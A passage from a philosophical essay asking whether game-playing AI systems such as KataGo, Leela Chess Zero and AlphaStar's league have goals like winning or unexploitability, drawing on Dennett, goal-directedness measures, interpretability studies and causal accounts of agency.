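KataGo might want to win and assume that its opponent plays as it does, or it might want to win against opponents that play as it does. Both descriptions lead to the same moves, so the moves alone can't show whether the assumption about opponents belongs to its beliefs or its desires.

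Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the reward or the planner to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. These assumptions are hard to check when the agent is human, but KataGo's search code is public, so we know part of its planner. The search favors moves with high estimates of winning, and it uses the actual result when it reaches the end of a game. That rules out the interpretation that KataGo aims to lose. The code doesn't settle whether KataGo aims to win or to get a high estimate, because the search uses the estimate to look for a win.

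### The intentional stance

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as if it had goals. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) sets out his three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical make-up, the design stance uses knowledge of how it is meant to work, and the intentional stance assumes that it acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires.

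A chess computer was one of Dennett's main examples. Its opponent can't follow the currents in its circuits and probably can't work through its program during a game. But the opponent can ask what a good player who wanted to win would do, and the answer is usually a useful prediction of the computer's move.

We can also predict KataGo's moves in most positions by assuming that it wants to win and plays well. This fails when KataGo's ring of stones is in danger, because a good player would save the ring and KataGo does not. The prediction works again if we also assume that KataGo mistakenly believes the ring is safe. When Pelrine attacked such programs by hand, he relied on them leaving the ring alone until it was too late to save it.

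On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about whether KataGo really wants to win. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg, cites his example of a thermostat, which we can describe about as simply by saying it follows a rule ("if it's cold, start heating") as by saying it wants the room to be warm. Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) holds that such systems deserve study as if they were agents, whoever is right. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that we can usually interpret one system as an agent in several ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

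### Measuring how goal-directed a player is

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of a system. A device description states directly how the system responds to each input, while an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. With equal initial odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability of agent = G / (G + D)

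where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a grid with four directions of movement and four coloured balloons as possible goals. Suppose nine of a system's ten moves are the best move towards the red balloon. By their formulas, G is about 1/1,320. If each move comes in a different situation, D is about one in a million, and the system is almost certainly an agent. If all ten come in the same situation and nine go in the same direction, a single habit explains most of them. D rises to 1/2,860, and the probability of an agent falls to 68 per cent.

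Strong Go programs look like agents by this standard, because they seldom meet the same position twice after the opening. Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's policy network as an example. A full description of how it works would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Nobody can do the calculation for Go, though, because nobody knows the best move in most positions.

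Distinguishing agents from devices is also difficult in theory. If a device description can be any computer program, it can include a program that works out the best move for a given goal. Every agent can then also be described as a device, and that description is longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount.

A second measure asks how well a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a system with imaginary players that pursue the goal with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between k options, the score is

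maximum over β of the average of [log q(d) − log(1/k)]

where d is the option the system takes and q(d) is the probability that the imaginary player gives it. That probability is proportional to exp(β × the value of d), so β represents skill. A score of zero means that the goal predicts no better than chance.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best imaginary player does the same. That player's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

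If KataGo saved the ring 5 per cent of the time in a set of positions where it could either save the ring and win or play elsewhere and lose, it would score 0.49 for the goal of winning, more than the first mouse scores for cheese. This is because β can be negative, so consistently choosing the worse option counts as much as consistently choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version that makes the score negative when behaviour is worse than chance. KataGo would then score −0.49 in these positions and high in ordinary games. Neither number shows whether KataGo misjudges the ring or has the goal of losing it.

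MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the situations a system actually meets. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour well when those situations change. By that standard, winning describes KataGo's goal well against human opponents and other programs, but badly against the adversary unless we add the misjudgement to the description.

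A theorem about measures of goal-directedness makes it harder to say exactly which goal a player has. If a decision influences an outcome only through some intermediate result, the decision scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate result as for goals about the outcome. In Go, moves affect who wins only through the final board, so any player is at least as goal-directed towards some kind of final board as towards winning.

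### Looking inside a chess network

Researchers can examine what a network computes as well as how it plays. If KataGo's network had learned only habits, it should map familiar patterns directly to moves. The best evidence on this comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its search. They found that in some positions the network represented later moves in the best line and used them to choose the first. Disturbing the network's activity on the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with a single best line, a simple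 probe trained on the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. Its look-ahead depended strongly on the position.

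A network trained this way can do more than repeat habits, even without search, but habit can still determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move and the final output didn't. In 87 per cent of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

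The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The network represented the later winning moves, and interfering with those representations made it less likely to choose the right first move. In 97.0 per cent of cases, its value head also rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and to fail 129 that it had solved.

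This is hard to describe as a false belief or a wrong goal. The value head evaluated the position correctly, and an earlier layer had the right move, but a general preference for safe play overrode both. To check that Leela's training targets wouldn't have favoured the quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets, and it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never came up in training, so a preference that usually makes sense carried over to puzzles where it doesn't.

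With enough search, Leela solves the puzzles its policy network gets wrong, because its value head can guide the search to the right move. But KataGo's value head is wrong about rings, so it can't guide the search correctly until the search comes close to the capture.

The chess results weaken the view that these networks have only habits, but they don't identify a goal, because looking ahead is useful both for winning and for reaching a position with a high estimate. The detailed experiments by Sandmann and colleagues also covered only one chess network, and KataGo's network may work differently.

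### Aiming at an equilibrium without aiming at it as such

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star. The Evening Star is Venus, so she is on her way to Venus, but she may not know it. Similarly, a Go player with the winning colour that tries to win from every position is aiming at what is in fact an equilibrium policy, but it doesn't follow that it aims at an equilibrium as such.

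In rock-paper-scissors, we could tell a player that aims to be unexploitable from one that aims to win as often as possible, because only the first would keep choosing at random against an opponent who always plays rock. In Go, the colour that can force a win faces no such trade-off, because forcing the win achieves both aims.

Aiming to win and aiming to be unexploitable can lead to different play in lost positions, where every policy is unexploitable. A player that aimed only to be unexploitable, and knew it was lost, would have no reason to prefer one move to another, but one that aimed to win would choose moves that made its opponent more likely to err.

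KataGo's match against Shin Jin-seo is a rough test of what KataGo aims at. KataGo won one of the three games, although Shin's handicap had probably given him a winning position. This result fits an aim to win better than an aim at equilibrium as such. It isn't conclusive, because a player that aimed at equilibrium but didn't know its position was lost would also keep trying.

KataGo's design does not suggest that it aims at equilibrium as such either, since neither its value head nor its search calculates how much the most damaging opponent could win. So there is good reason to say that KataGo aims at winning, but little reason to say that it aims at being unexploitable. For one colour, however, aiming at winning amounts to aiming at unexploitable play under another description.

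### Does talk of goals add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and explain it without giving KataGo a goal. KataGo's value head overrates groups that form rings. Search corrects the error when the capture is few enough moves away, and retraining corrects it for rings like those in the training games. When all moves look equally good, the program follows its policy head. This account explains all four facts, and adding that KataGo wants to win changes none of its predictions.

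Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because every goal can be divided into more specific ones. They point out that we can't easily tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. QZero's designers, for instance, built a bonus for the margin into its reward, but most of its moves would fit either aim.

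The usual models of goal-directedness assume a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. In a two-player game, each player's best move depends on the other's policy, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. To measure whether a Go program aims at perfect play, a researcher would first have to solve something close to the problem of perfect play.

They also doubt that networks store goals in a form we can read. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large networks, since the networks were very simple and the program was given only raw weights. Jenner and colleagues had much more success using a chess network's activity during a game, but they were looking for future moves, and it is less clear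 what to look for when the target is a goal.

The sceptic can call overrating a ring an error without assuming that the player is trying to win. The value head is trained to match the results of games, so its estimates can be wrong by that standard, just as a weather forecast can be wrong without having a goal. The objection that the sceptic's own description depends on a goal is therefore weak.

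Dennett's reply is better. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts his thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would miss real patterns in human behaviour if they didn't also recognise beliefs and desires. Someone who had only a complete list of KataGo's errors would miss a similar pattern. The list covers the positions where KataGo goes wrong, but assuming that it wants to win lets us predict roughly what it will do in the many more positions where it doesn't go wrong.

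Saying that KataGo is trying to win also predicts how it will play once its error is corrected. If it can detect the danger to its ring after a deeper search or more training, we should expect it to save the ring by any means the position allows, including moves that were never in its training games. The sceptic's description gives the same prediction only if it includes the search's preference for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, which is most of what people mean when they say that KataGo is trying to win.

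## Does the goal of unexploitability belong to the player, the training process or the population?

KataGo's design and play suggest that it tries to win, but not that it tries to be unexploitable. If anything in a self-play system has that goal, it may be the training process or the whole population of players. A population can at least be unexploitable, even when every member is easy to beat.

### A safe league of unsafe players

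Suppose a league has three rock-paper-scissors players, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because another member beats it every round. If the member who plays each round is picked at random with equal probability, any move the opponent makes beats one member, loses to another and ties with the third, so the opponent averages zero. The league as a whole plays the equilibrium, although no member does. Similarly, in fictitious play the average strategy converges to an equilibrium while the newest version stays easy to beat.

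We also can't assign each member a definite share of this safety. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same league with a second copy of the scissors player. In equilibrium, rock and paper each get a third of the probability, and the two copies can split the remaining third in any proportion.

The safety also depends on how the league picks its players. In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar as an equilibrium mixture of agents from its league, the "least exploitable set of complementary competitors". It drew these agents without replacement, so the same agent wouldn't play twice. In the three-player league, drawing this way would remove the safety. If rock comes up first, an opponent who knows the league can play scissors in the second round, which beats paper and ties with scissors, for an average gain of 0.5. Only one player is left for the third round, so the opponent can win a full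 point. The opponent gains 1.5 points on average over the three rounds, compared with zero if the league draws from all three players every time. AlphaStar's human opponents almost certainly couldn't have done this, because they would have had to know which agents a much larger league contained.

A single player can also be unexploitable. One program could contain all three players and roll the die itself, and its opponent would notice no difference. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in games where players remember everything they have seen and done, any mixture of policies is equivalent to a single policy that randomises move by move. In Go, the colour that can force a win doesn't need to randomise at all. Fictitious play and some leagues rely on the mixture for protection from exploitation. For its later games on Battle.net, AlphaStar used one main agent per race, so any such protection had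 to come from that agent.

### Members with opposite jobs

In ordinary self-play, the two sides' rewards add up to zero in every game, so the system's total reward never improves, even as its play goes from random to superhuman. If the system as a whole has an aim, it can't be to maximize the players' total reward.

Exploiters in AlphaStar's league, like main agents, learn from wins and losses. DeepMind describes their job as helping the main agent grow stronger by exposing its flaws, but an exploiter gets no reward when the main agent improves, and it does better if the flaw remains. The main exploiters' performance fell during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The league was therefore succeeding while the main exploiters got worse at the task they trained on.

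Even the main agents were trained to do more than win. In some games they received an extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the person constructed buildings. They were also penalized whenever their choices differed from those of the network that imitated people. Vinyals and colleagues used these incentives to keep the strategies varied.

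Balduzzi and colleagues designed a method in which each member trains only against the members it beats or ties with, and so ignores its own weaknesses. This might help by keeping the players different. In a noisy version of the three-player league, where rock beats scissors only slightly more often than it loses, rock learns to beat scissors more reliably and does nothing about paper. If it trained against paper instead, it would become more like scissors, and the three players would grow more alike. In two games about dividing limited resources, populations trained with the method beat self-play, as well as populations trained with PSRO's equilibrium rule or with equal weights on all earlier players.

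But this method is meant to achieve more than unexploitability. The noisy league and the reliable one are both unexploitable if we pick the player with a fair die. The reliable one is better only because it wins more against a predictable opponent, such as one who always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues want a population that can guarantee a tie against anyone and also take full advantage of opponents who make mistakes.

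### What each part is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a thing's function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping by earlier hearts helps explain why there are hearts today. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't why animals have them. A tool's history usually includes what its maker wanted it to do. Because function depends on history, a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does. A program that keeps losing could therefore still have the function of being unexploitable.

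DeepMind added exploiters to the league to expose flaws, so by this test that is their function, even though they are rewarded for winning.

Most of KataGo's training corrected its network's predictions about games between copies of KataGo, so the network's judgements of ordinary positions have the function of helping it play such games well. The developers also added positions containing rings of stones to the training to stop an attack. What the network learned from those positions has the function of making KataGo harder to exploit, even if a new kind of ring still defeats it.

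Philosophers disagree about how something learned during a single lifetime gets a function. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes a dispute between Millikan's theory and Justin Garson's. Garson holds that selection can give a thing a new function of its own even if nothing reproduces. Millikan's theory can instead derive the new function from an older one. Training a network is such a case, because it keeps changing the same set of numbers and doesn't breed new networks. On Millikan's theory, KataGo's treatment of rings would probably get its function from the training program, and so from the people who wrote and adjusted it. On Garson's theory, the network could have functions of its own, but only if training counts as selection. That is doubtful, because each training step calculates a correction to the network and doesn't choose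 among variants.

By the functional test, then, the goal of unexploitability, or something close to it, is present in some parts of these systems: the exploiters, the rule that matches main agents with opponents they lose to, and the ring positions. It doesn't follow that any of these parts, or a system as a whole, pursues that goal as a person would.

### Can a league be a group agent?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies, governments and universities, are agents in their own right. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that, for List and Pettit, an agent must have representations (such as beliefs), motivations (such as desires) and the capacity to act on both.

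A group's judgements can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which means deciding whether the contract was valid and whether the defendant did what it forbade. One judge accepts both points, the second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant did the forbidden thing. Each point has a two-to-one majority, so if the court decides point by point, it finds against the defendant, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win.

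KataGo as a single player arguably meets the three conditions for having the goal of winning. Its value estimates can count as representations, and its search's preference for high estimates can count as a motivation. It doesn't meet the conditions for the goal of being unexploitable, because it doesn't estimate its own exploitability.

A set of saved networks doesn't meet these conditions either, since files on a disk do nothing. But while AlphaStar's league was running, a central program called the coordinator kept a table estimating how often each player beat each other player. It scheduled matches and reset the exploiters, while other programs played more games to improve the table. We could call the table a representation and the preference for difficult opponents a motivation, and the coordinator acted on both by choosing the next matches.

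This is a limited kind of agency, and its goal is narrower than unexploitability. The table covers only players already in the league. Even if the table is accurate, a main agent that beats every player in it could lose every game to an opponent outside the league.

The league also differs from the court because none of its players judges whether the league is exploitable, whereas the court's judges vote on the questions it has to settle. The relevant representation and motivation both belong to the coordinator, a fairly simple program. Calling the whole league a group agent may add little to a description of what that program does.

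KataGo's training run has no exploiters, and nothing in it searches for opponents that could beat the current network. If we count the developers as part of the system, it easily meets the three conditions, because the developers knew about the ring attack, wanted to stop it and changed the training. The developers and their software together are much like a small company, but the beliefs and desires that matter belong to the developers.

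### Changing the consequences of actions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Applying this test doesn't require us to find beliefs or desires. A stone that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to the left, it was choosing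 its direction to get the cheese.

A second step separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if the side it reached no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

To apply the first step to the three-player league, suppose rock's win over scissors counts 2 points, while the other wins still count 1. The three players play as before. If the league keeps choosing each of them a third of the time, an opponent who always plays rock gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point a round on average. A program that recalculates the equilibrium avoids this by choosing rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, so that every opponent averages zero again.

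If the old rules are restored and the league faces only opponents who always play rock, a program that maximized points would always choose paper. The program that calculates the equilibrium keeps the weights at a third each. It changes them when the most damaging opponent could win more, but not when the actual opponents change their habits, as we should expect of a system whose goal is unexploitability. In this league, that goal belongs to the program that sets the weights, not to any of the players.

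Exploiters are in the league to make the main agents harder to exploit, but that is not the exploiters' own goal. If the league stopped using their discoveries to train the main agents, an exploiter facing the same opponents would still get the same rewards and learn the same policy.

### The causal test on KataGo

Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy is generally not an agent by their definition, because it is frozen after training and can't adapt if the effects of its actions change. The training process does meet the definition, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

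KataGo is a slight exception. Its network receives the rules of the game as input, so the finished program can adapt to some changes in what counts as winning.

The trained program can't adapt to a new attack. Its network stayed the same throughout its games against the original adversary. A person who kept losing to the same trick would probably have started to defend the ring.

We could test whether the training run aimed at unexploitability by making KataGo easier to beat without changing the games between its copies, then checking whether the training changed in response. The ring attack came close to being such an experiment. Anyone who had the adversary could beat KataGo, but the games in the training run stayed the same, so nothing in self-play alone would have prompted a correction. The training responded only when Wu added positions he chose from the adversary's games.

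The system that adapted was therefore the training run together with its developers. The developers also acted for the right reason, since they probably would not have spent hours collecting ring positions if the attack had failed. It is less clear whether they wanted a less exploitable program for its own sake or for another purpose, such as reliable analysis for people who study Go with KataGo. Their care not to weaken ordinary play suggests that unexploitability was one aim among several.

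Where we draw the boundary of the system affects the answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a decision, the test may label that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. A model of KataGo's training that left out Wu would make the choice of starting positions look like the training run's own decision.

We could also define the system more broadly to include the researchers who trained the adversaries. It then looks like a slow league in which the attackers act as exploiters, although nobody assigned them that role and no coordinator schedules the next attack.

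Parts with different goals can form a system with a goal that none of them has. Kenton and colleagues give the example of actor-critic learning, in which the critic aims to predict the reward for each action accurately and the actor aims to choose actions that the critic rates highly. If we treat only the critic as an agent, the system doesn't seem to be trying to influence the reward. A less detailed model that treats the whole system as one agent correctly shows that it is. We may likewise describe a league as one agent that removes its weaknesses, but only if the league as a whole responds to weaknesses by removing them.

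### Does a process need to want anything?

One objection is that a training process can't have a goal because it represents nothing. For ordinary self-play and the goal of unexploitability, this is largely right, because nothing in the process represents how well a best response would do. AlphaStar's league is a harder case because its table of results was an estimate that could be wrong, and that estimate guided what the league did next. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires understanding what could be gained or lost will find this table inadequate, but the same requirement would rule out many simple animals.

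Another objection is that the goal belongs only to the designers. We can test this by imagining that the designers left while training continued. If an exploiter in AlphaStar's league then found a new flaw in a main agent, the league would schedule more games between the two, and the main agent would probably learn to defend itself. KataGo's 2022 run would have kept producing networks that misjudged rings of stones. So AlphaStar's league could pursue something like unexploitability without its designers, at least against its own members, while KataGo's run couldn't.

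The designers still matter to the league, because the coordinator follows a fixed rule. If practice against difficult opponents started to make the main agents easier to exploit, the coordinator would keep arranging it. The designers would have changed the rule, just as they had moved on from fictitious play when it didn't produce strong enough agents. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat, which would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater started to cool it. People who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

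KataGo's developers changed its training in response to the ring attack, so an explanation of that change can stop with them. The argument could be extended indefinitely, since evolution created the developers, but evolution did not respond to the attack.

Evolution is also the most serious problem for the causal test. If a region stopped getting snow in winter, predators would see white hares more easily, and over many generations brown hares would probably replace them. Evolution adapts to the consequences of being white or brown, yet few people would say it wants hares to be hard to see. Passing the test therefore can't be enough for wanting something.

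The natural reply is to drop the word "wanting" and keep the weaker claim that some systems reliably correct departures from a certain result because they are departures from it. This claim doesn't imply any experience. List (2021), writing on group agents and artificial intelligence, likewise treats consciousness in artificial systems as a separate and very hypothetical matter.

Leagues also differ from evolution in why the opponents exist. Parasites can make their hosts more resistant over many generations, as exploiters do with main agents, but they exist because earlier parasites reproduced, not because they help their hosts. DeepMind kept exploiters in the league because they exposed flaws, and would have had good reason to remove them if the main agents had not improved. The comparison with evolution is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that plain self-play aims at unexploitability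 than to the same idea about leagues, because nobody chose the opponents in plain self-play for their ability to expose flaws.
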